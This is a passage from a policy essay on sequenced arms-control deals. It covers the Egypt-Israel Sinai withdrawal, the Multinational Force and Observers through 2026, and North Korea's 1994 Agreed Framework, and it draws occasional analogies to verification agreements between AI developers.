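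The September handover was much larger and left Egypt in control of more than 90 per cent of the Gulf of Suez, according to JTA's *Israel, in Third Pullout from Sinal Hands over Another 2700 Square Miles* (1979). The Egyptian army still had to stay out of the new area until Israel reached the interim line. In November Israel returned Mount Sinai and the monastery of Santa Katerina early, so that Sadat could go there to mark the second anniversary of his visit to Jerusalem. JTA's *Israel Pulls out of Sinai Area Two Months Ahead of Schedule* (1979) called this a goodwill gesture, but Israel gave up little by it, since it would have had to hand over the same ground in January.

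The Alma oil field supplied a quarter of Israel's oil, JTA's *Alma Oilfields Returned to Egypt* reported. Israel gave it up two months before Egypt had to begin normal relations. In January Israel gave up the rest of the land west of the interim line, so it had returned two-thirds of Sinai before Egypt sent an ambassador. Israel's embassy in Cairo opened on 18 February, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Israeli Embassy opens in Cairo* (1980). EBSCO's *Egypt and Israel Establish Diplomatic Relations* dates the exchange of ambassadors to 27 February, two days after Sadat's one-month deadline.

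The exchange was uneven. Israel handed over five areas before Egypt had to send anyone to Tel Aviv. Israel then kept a third of the peninsula for 26 months after Egypt had carried out most of what it had promised. That third contained what Israel valued most, and it worked as a deposit. If Egypt went back on the treaty before April 1982, it risked not getting that land back.

### What each side could take back

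After April 1982 Israel could take back what it had given up only by war. It had removed some 85,000 tons of equipment by November 1979 and demolished its warning station at Umm Khashiba, which it had built into a mountainside at a cost of hundreds of millions of Israeli pounds. The oil wells and airfields were in Egyptian territory, and the settlers had left.

Egypt could have cancelled its recognition of Israel with a letter, but never did. In September 1982 it recalled its ambassador after a Lebanese militia allied with Israel massacred Palestinian civilians in Beirut, and it did not send another for four years. It also reduced cooperation without breaking the treaty. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, found that Egypt had implemented only limited parts of eleven agreements on normal relations. The two countries' broadcasters stopped cooperating after a single joint programme,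 which celebrated the withdrawal. An AI developer that promised not to use a model could, like Egypt, easily reverse its concession, whereas one that destroyed the model's files could, like Israel, recover what it gave up only at great expense.

Egypt's other concession, limits on its forces in Sinai, was harder to reverse unnoticed. The treaty allowed one Egyptian division in the west of Sinai, lightly armed border units further east and only police along the border. To threaten Israel with an armoured invasion, Egypt would have had to bring more tanks over the canal and drive them across well over a hundred kilometres of desert while outside monitors watched. Israel could no longer station its army in Sinai, but it would still have warning of an attack, which was probably worth more to it than an exchange of ambassadors.

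In October 1979, the CIA's *The Arab-Israeli Military Balance*, written with the other intelligence agencies, concluded that the treaty had significantly reduced the military threat to Israel. Israel would have overwhelming superiority over the remaining Arab states, which could not buy enough weapons within five years to make up for the loss of Egypt. The treaty also made it riskier for Egypt to rejoin them, at a time when its forces were already deteriorating.

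The same estimate warned that a more secure Israel might strike harder at its other opponents, and that Israel did not expect its operations in Lebanon to endanger the peace with Egypt. Israel invaded Lebanon on 6 June 1982, six weeks after leaving Sinai. MERIP's *The Cold Peace* (1985) presents the invasion as the treaty's clearest consequence. Israel had already invaded southern Lebanon in 1978, before the treaty, so the peace cannot be the whole cause. But the peace removed the danger of a second front, and the agencies had foreseen this possibility almost three years in advance.

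### Runways, oil and a disputed guarantee

Begin still had to persuade Israelis to give up real assets for an Egyptian promise. The United States again supplied side payments, larger than those of 1975. The Special International Security Assistance Act of 1979 provided $4.8 billion for the two countries. Israel received $3 billion, mostly in loans but including an $800 million grant towards two new air bases in the Negev desert. Egypt received $1.8 billion, mostly in loans to buy weapons. The United States also promised to have the new bases working before Israel had to leave its old ones in Sinai. Money alone would not have been enough, because the Israeli air force needed working bases throughout the withdrawal.

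Egypt agreed to sell Israel two million tons of oil a year, the amount the Alma wells had produced. At the first year's price of $23.50 a barrel, this would cost Israel more than $300 million. JTA expected Egypt to ask for $32.50 a barrel after that, in line with a recent open-market price in Rotterdam.

Egypt could also stop selling, so the United States extended its supply guarantee from five years to fifteen. JTA's *U.S. Notes with Satisfaction Israel's Return of Oilfields* reported that Begin had made the extension a condition of returning the fields, whose loss left Israel entirely dependent on foreign oil. The details took more than another year to settle. When the United States and Israel signed the agreement at the White House in October 1980, Carter recalled his promise that "peace with Egypt would not lessen Israel's oil security", according to JTA's *Israel, U.S. Sign Oil Agreement*.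 Israel would have to pay top American prices for any oil it bought.

The guarantee against Egyptian cheating caused more trouble. On the day of the treaty, the United States and Israel signed a memorandum, reproduced in USIP's *Memorandum of Agreement between the Governments of the United States of America* (1979). If Egypt blockaded Israeli shipping, broke the force limits or attacked, the United States would be "prepared to consider, on an urgent basis" a stronger American presence in the area, emergency supplies and naval action. But Israel would first have to satisfy the United States that a violation had occurred, and the United States would choose the response, so a reluctant president could avoid nearly all of what the memorandum promised.

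Egypt nevertheless took the draft as a threat. Prime Minister Khalil received it at two in the afternoon on the day before the ceremony. *Letter From Egyptian Prime Minister Khalil to Secretary of State Vance* gives sixteen reasons for rejecting it. Khalil complained that the draft "assumes that Egypt is the side liable to violate its obligations", that it let Washington punish "threats of violations", and that it could look like an alliance against Egypt. He declared it null and void as far as Egypt was concerned, but Sadat still signed the treaty.

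JTA's *U.S. Seeks to Defuse Egyptian Anger over U.S.-Israel Memorandum* reported that the State Department's legal adviser, Herbert Hansell, emphasised that the United States would have to consult and follow its constitutional processes before acting. This may have calmed Egypt a little, but each qualification of this kind also made the promise less useful to Israel, because a guarantor that has to reassure both parties has trouble deterring either of them.

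Carter did give both leaders one assurance in the same words. If the UN failed to provide the force the treaty called for, he wrote, the president would ensure that an acceptable multinational force took its place (Jewish Virtual Library, *Israel-Egypt Peace Treaty*, 1979). Within three years, the United States had to honour that promise.

### An assassination, a razed town and a beach

On 6 October 1981 Islamist soldiers shot Sadat dead at a military parade. Much of the peace had rested on his personal word, and Israel still held the last third of Sinai. Israelis could reasonably ask whether his successor would keep the treaty once Egypt had the land back. Sadat's vice-president, Hosni Mubarak, took over and said he would. He also had a strong reason to be patient, since a breach before April 1982 would have given Israel an excuse to stay.

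In January 1982 the Israeli defence minister, Ariel Sharon, and the Egyptian foreign minister, Kamal Hassan Ali, reached an accord on the last handover. They planned to meet again on 15 March in case of problems, according to Papers Past's *Israel Egypt sign accord*, and a Cairo newspaper expected Egyptian officials to begin work in southern Sinai in late February. The land Israel still held had served as a deposit that kept Egypt to the treaty. Egypt held no equivalent deposit from Israel, whose government had to choose to give up the land after Sadat, who had negotiated for it, was dead.

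Israel also had to remove its own citizens. In September 1978, the Knesset voted 84 to 19 to approve the Camp David agreements, including the loss of the settlements. More than three years later, opponents of the withdrawal barricaded themselves in Yamit and attacked soldiers from the rooftops. JTA's *A New Chapter Begins* reported that the army removed about 2,000 militants and destroyed 600 houses, leaving only a synagogue standing. The Center for Israel Education's *April 25, 1982* dates the evacuation and destruction to two days before the final handover.

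Sharon said that he had razed the town to prevent bloodshed. Some militants had already slipped back through army roadblocks, and Rabbi Haim Druckman announced a new party in the ruins to campaign for Israel's return. Destroying the houses left them less to return to. Egypt had to promise to send back any demonstrators it found within eight hours. The evacuation was also evidence of Israel's commitment, because a government that sends soldiers against its supporters to meet a deadline probably means to keep its word. But it left Israelis much less willing to do anything similar elsewhere, and Sharon called Sinai the "red line in Israeli concessions".

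Peres, then leader of the opposition, praised the army and Begin's punctuality but thought Israel had given up too much. He said he knew from his own conversations with Sadat that Egypt would have let Israel keep using air bases in Sinai, but Sadat had since died and could not confirm this.

Israel left on time on 25 April, except from Taba, a strip of beach next to Eilat with a holiday village and an unfinished luxury hotel. The two governments disagreed about where the old boundary pillars had stood. The treaty provided for negotiation first and then conciliation or arbitration. Egypt wanted binding arbitration, while Israel preferred non-binding conciliation. In September 1986 they agreed to put the question to five arbitrators, and Egypt sent an ambassador to Israel again. In September 1988 the tribunal found for Egypt at Taba by four votes to one, the Israeli member dissenting. Israel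 handed over the beach in March 1989.

The delay of almost seven years mattered little because Taba covered only about a square kilometre. Both governments had been willing to carry out the rest of the withdrawal without waiting for a ruling. It is hard to believe that either would have done so if the air bases had been in dispute.

### How much did the order of the steps matter?

The order of the concessions may have mattered much less than the interests behind them. The Cairo Review credits the peace mainly to shared strategic interests and gives monitoring a secondary role. By 1978 Egypt had fought well enough in one war to recover its pride and had learned that it could not retake Sinai by force. Peace could free Israel from its most dangerous front. Sadat had expelled his Soviet military advisers in 1972, before the first disengagement, and needed a new patron.

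Hamzawy and colleagues give more weight to the aid that patron provided. American aid replaced Soviet support and gave Sadat material benefits to set against criticism at home, while military supplies made withdrawal easier for Israel. The aid continued after the last handover, and Egypt has received more than $50 billion in American military grants since 1979, according to The Washington Institute's *The U.S.-Egypt Military Relationship*. This continuing reward, which B lacked in the ten-slice exchange, helps explain why Egypt kept the treaty after 1982, when Israel had no more land to withhold.

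On this view, AI developers should be cautious about copying the treaty's timetable without an equivalent of the American aid. The United States could pay both Egypt and Israel because it was much richer than either and wanted both as allies. No outside power is in that position with the United States and China.

Later peace talks give this view some support but also show its limits. The Oslo agreements of the 1990s failed even though they included a phased Israeli withdrawal in the West Bank and Gaza, so sequencing is clearly not enough. Hamzawy and colleagues also record large American incentives for both Israelis and Palestinians in those years, so money was not enough either.

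Unlike the Oslo agreements, which left borders, refugees and Jerusalem for later, the 1979 treaty fixed the final outcome in advance. The Cairo Review argues that long timetables with an unclear end give opponents time to wreck them. The treaty's stages were also slow, but when Egypt opened the canal to Israeli ships, it already knew the date by which Israel had to leave and the line it had to withdraw behind, except at the disputed beach of Taba.

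## The Multinational Force and Observers, 1982 to 2026

The treaty's limits on forces in Sinai have no end date, so they still needed monitoring after Israel left in April 1982. Egypt and Israel had expected the United Nations to do this, but the work went instead to the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), an independent body that answers to the two governments and still operates in 2026.

### Why the UN stayed out

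Under the treaty, Egypt and Israel would ask the UN for troops and observers, which only the Security Council could approve. The negotiators expected Soviet opposition, according to Soyka's *Adaptation in Multinational Organizations* (2018), a US Army major's study of the force. Carter therefore promised both leaders a substitute force on the day they signed. The Soviet Union, whose ally Syria opposed the treaty, did threaten a veto. On 18 May 1981, less than a year before Israel was due to leave Sinai, the Council's president announced that its members could not agree.

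Egypt and Israel negotiated a replacement with American help and signed a protocol to the treaty in Washington on 3 August 1981. The protocol, which the MFO publishes, gave a new body the tasks that the treaty had assigned to the UN. The new body had to be in place by 20 March 1982 and start work at 1 p.m. on 25 April, the day of the last handover.

Going outside the UN changed the rules on when the peacekeepers could leave and which countries could send them. Under the treaty, UN troops could leave only if all five permanent members of the Security Council voted for it, or if Egypt and Israel agreed otherwise. The protocol gives the Council no vote, so the MFO stays until both countries agree to end or replace it. The treaty had also excluded soldiers from the five permanent members. The protocol requires only that Egypt and Israel agree on which countries send troops, and they chose to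 include the United States. The Soviet threat thus led to an American battalion in Sinai, a result Moscow is unlikely to have wanted.

### Who runs it and who pays

Egypt and Israel jointly appoint a director-general for four years and can replace him early. With their approval, the director-general appoints a military commander, who must have a different nationality. The first two were Leamon Hunt, a retired American diplomat, and the Norwegian general Fredrik Bull-Hansen, according to the MFO's *Preparation*. Gunmen murdered Hunt in 1984 in Rome, where his successors still work.

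The protocol makes Egypt and Israel share equally whatever costs others do not cover. In practice they and the United States each pay a third, according to the MFO's *Origins*, which presents this as a way to keep all three governments interested in the work. It is hard for a monitor to be impartial about the people who pay it, but Egypt and Israel pay equal shares, so the MFO has little to gain by favouring either. An AI monitor that got most of its income from one company would be much easier to suspect of bias.

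The force's annual budget exceeded $100 million in the first few years and halved within a decade, according to Assaf Orion's *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation* (INSS). By 2002, Egypt, Israel and the United States were each paying $15 million a year, according to the Washington Institute's *The Future of the Multinational Force and Observers in Sinai*. Attacks on the force later drove up its security costs, and *The MFO 2.0* (Schenker, 2016) put the total budget at $86 million.

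The force has shrunk by more than half. The figures below come mainly from INSS, Schenker, and Orion and Thompson's *Avoiding an Epic Mistake* (2020). The early total could exceed the protocol's cap of 2,000 because the cap covers only the three infantry battalions, not the pilots, sailors, engineers and headquarters staff.

| | Troops | Americans among them | Outposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1980s | about 2,700 | almost 1,200 | 44 |
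| 2015–16 | about 1,700 | 707 | 25 manned, 3 unmanned |
| 2020 | 1,156 | 454 | 6 manned, plus cameras |
| October 2025 | 1,165 | 465 | – |

These soldiers watch, check and report, but they cannot enforce anything, and they carry only the weapons a peacekeeping force needs. If an Egyptian armoured brigade drove past them towards Israel, they would have no orders to stop it. Aronson (2020), in *Whither the MFO?*, points out that nobody meant the American battalion to fight. But an invader would still have to reckon with the Americans in its path, and Orion and Thompson call them a "tripwire". In 1977, American auditors had reached a similar view of the watch stations.

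### The four zones

The treaty divides the area into four limited-force zones. Zones A, B and C run from west to east across Sinai, and Zone D is a narrow strip on the Israeli side of the border. The table gives the limits from the treaty's first annex, reproduced in the United Nations' *Egypt-Israel peace treaty* (1979).

| Zone | Permitted forces | Maximum personnel | Permitted weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
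| A, western Sinai | One Egyptian mechanised infantry division | 22,000 | 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces, 126 anti-aircraft guns, 480 armoured personnel vehicles, individual anti-aircraft missiles |
| B, central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions | 4,000 | Light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C, eastern Sinai | Egyptian civil police and the monitoring force | No figure for police | Light weapons for police |
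| D, inside Israel | Four Israeli infantry battalions | 4,000 | 180 armoured personnel vehicles and individual anti-aircraft missiles, but no tanks or artillery |

INSS gives only two battalions for Zone B. The treaty text has four, as do Orion and Thompson.

The troop limits restrict Egypt more than Israel, even though they allow Egypt 26,000 soldiers and Israel 4,000. Egypt's zones cover the whole of Sinai, while Israel can station any forces it chooses behind its narrow strip. Israel may keep four battalions at the border, where Egypt is not allowed any soldiers.

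The rules for aircraft are also lopsided. Egyptian fighters may fly over Zone A but not over the rest of Sinai, whereas Israeli fighters may fly over all of Israel, including Zone D. Neither country may build a military airfield or naval port in any of the zones, which barely restricts Israel but prevents Egypt from building them anywhere in Sinai. Egypt also had to promise to use the airfields Israel left near the border only for civilian purposes.

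Equal zones would have been impractical. Israel is little more than 100 kilometres across at its widest, so a zone as deep as Sinai would have run from the Egyptian border into Jordan. Egypt was also regaining land it had lost, and probably judged that this was worth accepting limits on its army there. Any agreement between AI developers of different sizes may need unequal limits too. The party with the tighter limits will then have a lasting reason to ask for looser ones, as Egypt has had since 1982.

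### What happens when one side suspects the other

Suppose Israel believes that Egypt has moved tanks into Zone B. The MFO's civilian observers check the zones by land and air at least twice a month, so they may find the tanks during a routine inspection. An officer from the army being inspected goes with them, and the MFO has to clear its inspection flights with the country concerned. These arrangements protect the observers from accidents, but they also give the army some notice.

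If Israel does not want to wait, it can request an extra inspection, which the MFO must carry out within 48 hours, compared with the 24 hours the UN had in 1975. The observers count the tanks, and the commander refers the case to the director-general, who decides whether it is a violation. The commander must report to Egypt and Israel simultaneously, within 24 hours of the inspection or of confirming a violation. Egypt then has 48 hours to remove the tanks and tell the MFO that it has done so.

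If Egypt denies the violation or refuses to correct it, the dispute goes to liaison officers from the two countries. The treaty provides for an Egyptian liaison office in El Arish and an Israeli one in Beersheba, with a direct telephone line between them. The officers meet at least once a month, and within 24 hours if either country or the MFO commander asks. They can settle a dispute only by agreement, and if they fail, they refer it to their military superiors. The only step after that is the treaty's general procedure for disputes, which took almost seven years to settle the dispute over the beach at Taba. The MFO cannot impose a penalty at any stage.

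Even when everyone cooperates, the process from request to correction can take five days, and an armoured division could cross Sinai in less time. The procedure therefore works better against a slow build-up or a careless breach than against a surprise attack. To guard against surprise, Israel relies on its own intelligence and on the distance Egyptian tanks would have to travel. An agreement on AI would need a faster procedure unless some equivalent of that distance delayed a breakout.

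The MFO reports its findings to the two governments, not to the public. According to INSS, it stopped publishing its annual report in 2015, after people had used the reports for political ends. Privacy makes it easier for a government to correct a violation without looking weak, but outsiders cannot count the violations, as they could when the American field mission reported ninety.

### Border guards at Rafah

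The first large exception to the limits came with Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005. Israel had held the Philadelphi corridor, a strip about 13 kilometres long between Gaza and Egypt, to stop weapons reaching Palestinian armed groups. It wanted Egypt to guard the border instead. But the Egyptian side lay in Zone C, where Egypt could station only police, and the police had failed to stop the smuggling.

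On 1 September 2005 Egypt and Israel signed an agreement of 83 clauses that let Egypt replace the police with 750 border guards. The agreement allowed the guards about 500 assault rifles, 67 light machine guns and 31 police-style vehicles, according to The Washington Institute, but no heavy armoured vehicles, fortifications or arms depots. The MFO would inspect them every week, and the two countries would review the arrangement every year and alone resolve any dispute. Egyptian guards began to deploy on 10 September and Israel left the corridor two days later, in a small exchange much like those of the 1970s.

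*A New Reality on the Egypt-Gaza Border (Part II)* (Herzog, 2005) reported that Egypt's negotiators tried to present the agreement as the first stage in deploying several thousand soldiers along the whole border with Israel. Israelis feared that this would undo the demilitarisation of Sinai. The two sides therefore wrote into the agreement that it did not amend the treaty, and Israel kept a veto over further deployments along the border. Herzog, who had negotiated for Israel, thought that Egypt had always been careful not to break the military annex in any fundamental way.

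In the days after Israel left, the guards failed to stop thousands of people from crossing the border in both directions and smugglers from bringing large quantities of arms into Gaza. Egypt and Israel have amended the arrangement three times, in July 2007, April 2018 and November 2021, according to MFO's *Our mission*. The 2021 amendment allowed more guards with better equipment, but neither army gave details, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Egypt, Israel Agree on More Egypt Border Forces in Sinai*.

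### Permission to exceed the limits

Either Egypt or Israel can demand a review of the treaty's limits. The review must begin within three months, but both must consent to any amendment. They have preferred to leave the text unchanged and use a procedure called Agreed Activities. Egypt asks to bring in forces that the treaty forbids, and Israel agrees to a particular deployment. The MFO then checks that the forces match what Israel approved and does not report them as violations.

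INSS describes these exceptions as temporary and reversible. They let Egypt deploy more troops without Israel conceding that Egypt has a right to them. If Israel withdraws its consent, the old limit applies again. An amendment would have raised the limit permanently and forced both governments to defend the change in public.

AI developers might need a similar procedure. A company that had stopped using a model's hacking skills might want to use them again for a few weeks to defend its customers against criminals. Its rivals would then face the same dual-use problem that Israel faces when Egypt sends tanks into Sinai to fight insurgents.

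### The insurgency and the tanks

The procedure became far more important after Egypt's President Mubarak lost power in early 2011. Armed groups in Sinai grew bolder as the state weakened. In August 2011 they attacked Israel from Egyptian territory, and people on both sides died in the fighting that followed. A month later a crowd stormed the Israeli embassy in Cairo, and Egyptian troops rescued the staff.

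In August 2012 jihadists killed 16 Egyptian border guards, seized their armoured vehicle and drove it into Israel, where tanks and aircraft stopped them. Egypt's new defence minister, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, responded with a large operation in northern Sinai. According to Schenker, Egypt sent in a tank battalion without getting clear Israeli consent. Israel might have treated this as a breach of the treaty, especially since Egypt's new president, Mohamed Morsi, came from the Muslim Brotherhood, which was openly hostile to Israel.

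David Satterfield, the MFO's director-general, travelled between the two governments, carrying messages and working out procedures that both could accept. Israel later approved such deployments. Orion and Thompson credit Satterfield with helping to contain the crisis, and argue that outsiders underrate the MFO because such work is invisible when it succeeds. Thompson commanded the force from 2014 to 2017, so they have some reason to think well of it. Israel also had its own reason to accept the tanks, which were being used against people who had just attacked it. But a monitor with no power to punish was probably more useful here than one obliged to declare a violation and demand a penalty.

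The army overthrew Morsi in July 2013, and the fighting in Sinai became a long campaign against a branch of Islamic State. Israel repeatedly agreed to Egypt's requests to deploy more troops there. In February 2018 the Egyptian chief of staff said that 88 battalions were operating in Zones A to C. By Orion and Thompson's count, the treaty permits 34, including 30 in Zone A. Battalions vary in size, so the comparison is rough, but Egypt evidently had more than twice the permitted number. Aronson adds that Israel had approved combat aircraft and tanks across the peninsula.

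### Leaving the northern camp

The insurgents also attacked the monitors. In September 2012 militants broke into the MFO's North Camp at al-Gorah, near the Gaza border, and wounded four peacekeepers. In June 2015 they shelled its airfield. That September two roadside bombs wounded four American and two Fijian soldiers. An American sergeant told a reporter that the camp was "very similar to Afghanistan", with mortar rounds and stray bullets coming in.

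The United States sent 75 more soldiers to protect the force, and then the MFO moved most of its people out of danger. In the spring of 2016 it left seven outposts in northern Sinai, and in June three more in the centre and south. It moved its headquarters to South Camp, at Sharm el-Sheikh, and kept a smaller base in the north. Cameras replaced some in-person monitoring. Schenker expected the MFO to add other forms of surveillance, perhaps including cameras on tethered balloons, satellite images and photographs from U-2 aircraft.

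Soyka concludes that the MFO changed thoroughly but too slowly, partly because its habits and management came from a quieter period. It did better than the UN force on the Golan Heights, which largely stopped functioning when armed groups threatened it. But the monitors were leaving northern Sinai just as Egypt's largest deployments were arriving, so Israel had to judge a larger Egyptian force with fewer people on the ground. Cameras can count the tanks that pass on a road, but inspecting a depot or asking an officer what is inside requires a person.

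### Does the force still need Americans?

The Pentagon has tried several times to withdraw its soldiers from the Sinai. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, said in 2002, "I do not believe that we still need our forces in the Sinai". That May, he suggested to Israel's prime minister that the United States reduce its contingent. American officials proposed keeping the infantry and withdrawing the logistics battalion, but Egypt and Israel objected. There were further reviews in 2007 and 2015. Most of the reviews led to fewer American soldiers, but none ended the deployment.

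In 2020 the US Army began planning to leave the force completely by the end of 2021 to concentrate on China and Russia. According to Orion and Thompson, the Defense Department argued that Egypt and Israel no longer needed an intermediary, that other countries could replace the American troops, and that those troops would be more useful elsewhere.

On the first point, Orion and Thompson reply that relations were good partly because of the force. Israel approved Egyptian deployments promptly because the MFO confirmed what had arrived. On the second, they argue that no acceptable country could replace the eight American helicopters that carried inspectors and evacuated the wounded, and that the other contributors would soon leave after the Americans did. On the third, they say leaving would free only 452 soldiers, less than 0.05 percent of the army.

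The third reply is the most convincing, since the saving was tiny. The first is harder to assess because by 2020 Egyptian and Israeli officers had many ways to talk without the MFO, including the liaison cells that the 2005 agreement placed in each other's chain of command along the Gaza border. Aronson concludes that the force's best days are over, but he also reports that Egypt and Israel both wanted the Americans to stay, mainly as a symbol of Washington's commitment. The United States did not leave, and its contingent in October 2025 was slightly larger than in 2020.

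### The Gaza war and the position in 2026

The war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 brought the Gaza border back into dispute. In May 2024 Israeli tanks took the Rafah crossing, and the army then occupied the corridor it had left in 2005. This time Egypt complained about excess forces, because the corridor is in Zone D, where the treaty permits Israeli infantry but no tanks.

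In 2025 Israeli officials publicly accused Egypt of deploying more troops and building more military facilities in Sinai than Israel had approved. Egypt replied that it was securing its own border and respecting the treaty. Some Israeli analysts had warned since before 2020 that Egypt's new military infrastructure could support a much larger campaign than one against insurgents.

By October 2026, Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, had warned that Israel would seize Sinai if Egypt attacked. Sisi, by then Egypt's president, responded in a speech marking the anniversary of the 1973 war. He denied having any "territorial ambitions" and called the 1979 treaty the only "governing framework" for relations with Israel, according to Al-Monitor's *Sisi says Egypt has no ‘territorial ambitions’ after Israel’s Smotrich threatens Sinai* (2026).

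The MFO continued to operate. On 3 December Asharq Al-Awsat's *قيادة جديدة للقوات الدولية في سيناء تعزز استمرار معاهدة السلام المصرية* (2026) reported that a new commander had taken over at a ceremony in Sharm el-Sheikh. The four zones and their limits remain in force as Egypt and Israel wrote them in 1979. But the limits no longer show how many Egyptian soldiers are in Sinai, because that number depends on exceptions whose terms the two governments mostly keep private.

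### Did the exceptions save the limits or wear them away?

INSS credits the treaty's survival to its combination of fixed limits and flexible exceptions. Without the exceptions, Egypt in 2012 would have had to either leave jihadists near the Israeli border or openly break the treaty, which would have forced Israel to choose between tolerating the breach and a confrontation it did not want. Because there was a procedure for exceptions, both countries could treat the tanks as a practical matter.

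Aronson is more critical, arguing that Egypt and Israel agreed to ignore the limits rather than change them, which left the MFO monitoring a treaty that both countries had agreed to violate. Inspectors have nothing to report when they find a forbidden battalion that has permission to be there.

Orion, who praised the flexibility in 2016, wrote with Thompson in 2020 that it had led to an "erosion of the treaty limitations" and a gradual remilitarisation of Sinai. They thought this made the monitors more necessary, whereas Aronson took much the same facts as a sign that the force had outlived its purpose.

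The exceptions may be hard to reverse. Israel can withdraw its consent, but it cannot force 88 battalions to leave, and the roads, bases and depots built for them will remain even if they do. The insurgency had largely died down by 2023, which removed the main reason for the extra troops, but Israel's complaints two years later suggest that many of them, or at least their facilities, were still there. The exceptions probably saved the treaty in 2012 but undid much of the demilitarisation that Israel had received in exchange for Sinai. If the two governments had published an end date for each deployment, Egypt would have had to ask for each extension, and both publics could have seen whether the troops left.

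## North Korea and Iran: step-for-step deals over dual-use nuclear technology

An observer who finds a tank in the wrong zone of Sinai knows what it is for. Nuclear equipment is harder to judge because it can make either fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 agreed to restrict such equipment in exchange for staged rewards. North Korea was to get oil and reactors, and Iran was to get relief from sanctions. Both deals worked for a while and then collapsed.

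A country can make the core of a nuclear bomb in two ways. It can run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and then extract this from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Or it can enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. A working reactor gives off heat that satellites can detect, whereas a centrifuge hall can look like a warehouse from above.

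### What North Korea agreed to freeze

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1992 it declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects civilian nuclear plants. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) repeats unverified accounts that North Korea admitted to having about 90 grams of plutonium, all from reprocessing damaged fuel on one occasion. But the inspectors concluded that it had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989.

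North Korea then kept the inspectors out of two suspect sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting them set aside the fuel rods that could have shown how much plutonium it had already extracted.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to stop work at five facilities: a small reactor at Yongbyon, the plants that made and reprocessed its fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. It also agreed to store the spent fuel it had just unloaded, which held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs.

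In return, an international consortium would build two light-water reactors, a type that American officials thought harder to misuse, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, nearly half of what it needed. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange both.

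| Stage | North Korea's step | The other side's step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a month of signing | Stops work at the five facilities and admits monitors | Arranges the first oil | Done by early 1995 |
| Reactor supply agreement | Lets inspectors back into its smaller nuclear sites | Signs the agreement | Done by March 1996 |
| Main buildings of the first reactor finished | Accounts fully for its past plutonium | Completes the buildings | Never reached |
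| Key nuclear parts arrive | Starts sending its spent fuel abroad | Delivers the parts | Never reached |
| Reactors completed | Dismantles the frozen facilities | Finishes both reactors | Never reached |

American officials thought this order protected them. If North Korea quit early, it would keep only some oil and some help storing its fuel, and if it quit later, it would have the "empty shells" of two reactors. North Korea also had protection, since it regarded its unexplained nuclear past as leverage to make the Americans deliver. It kept its plants intact too, so it could reverse its main concession.

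### Late oil and unfinished reactors

The consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), depended on contributions from its members. By 1998 it was $47 million in debt and behind on oil deliveries, and North Korea had responded by starting maintenance at its reprocessing plant, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*. Deliveries then became more regular. By July 1999 they totaled 1.9 million tons and had cost $222 million, Jones (1999) told Congress in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Reactor construction fell much further behind. KEDO broke ground in August 1997 but did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

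American officials had expected inspectors to start checking North Korea's past plutonium production in about 1999. But the Agreed Framework tied the checks to a stage of construction rather than a date, so every construction delay also postponed them. Meanwhile, evidence was being lost because some of the radioactive substances that record a fuel rod's history decay within a few years. From 1995, the IAEA warned repeatedly that it might never be able to verify North Korea's declaration. North Korea replied that the inspectors were asking too early, and the terms of the agreement gave that reply some support.

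In July 1998, the *State Dept Daily Briefing* (1998) confirmed that North Korea would get no key reactor parts until it had accounted for its past nuclear activities. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reported that the new George W. Bush administration wanted to bring the full inspections forward. That would have meant asking North Korea to complete its side of the third stage while KEDO was still years from completing its own.

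The oil needed monitoring too, since North Korea had promised to use it only for heating and electricity. KEDO put flow meters in seven power and heating plants but could not track the oil in storage or on the railways. Fluctuations in the power supply repeatedly disabled the equipment. At the Sonbong plant, which burned more than half the oil, the meters failed for over three months in early 1999. North Korea reported unusually high consumption during those months, and the figure returned to normal once the meters were working again. Its officials blamed a shortage of hydroelectric power and a leak from an open storage pit. The State Department acknowledged some evidence that North Korea had diverted perhaps 5 per cent of the oil, which was too little to threaten the deal.

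### What the inspectors saw at Yongbyon

Inspectors stayed in North Korea throughout the freeze. They sealed equipment, installed cameras and could visit some areas on 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. They were confident that the three working plants had shut down and that nobody was building the two larger reactors. By January 1998 about 95 per cent of the spent fuel was in canisters.

Other things remained hidden from the inspectors, even at sites they visited. North Korea said it had made only half the graphite blocks it needed for one of the unfinished reactors and none for the other, and the IAEA could not rule out a hidden stock. North Korea also refused to let inspectors put instruments on the tanks of liquid waste, which held clues to its earlier reprocessing. It ran some of the reprocessing equipment briefly each month, saying it had to keep the machines in working order in case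 the deal collapsed.

The inspectors knew that North Korea was making no new plutonium at Yongbyon, but they did not know how much it already had. They had no right to search the rest of the country for a centrifuge plant.

### The uranium programme and the collapse

In October 2002 an American delegation confronted North Korean officials with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The Americans said the North Koreans acknowledged it, but North Korea later denied this. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment directly, but it committed North Korea to carrying out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants.

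KEDO announced on 14 November that it would stop the oil from December (Kerr, 2002, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*). It said future shipments would depend on "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the uranium programme. North Korea told the IAEA on 12 December that it would restart its frozen plants (IAEA, 2002). It began cutting the seals on 21 December and had expelled the inspectors by the end of the month. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

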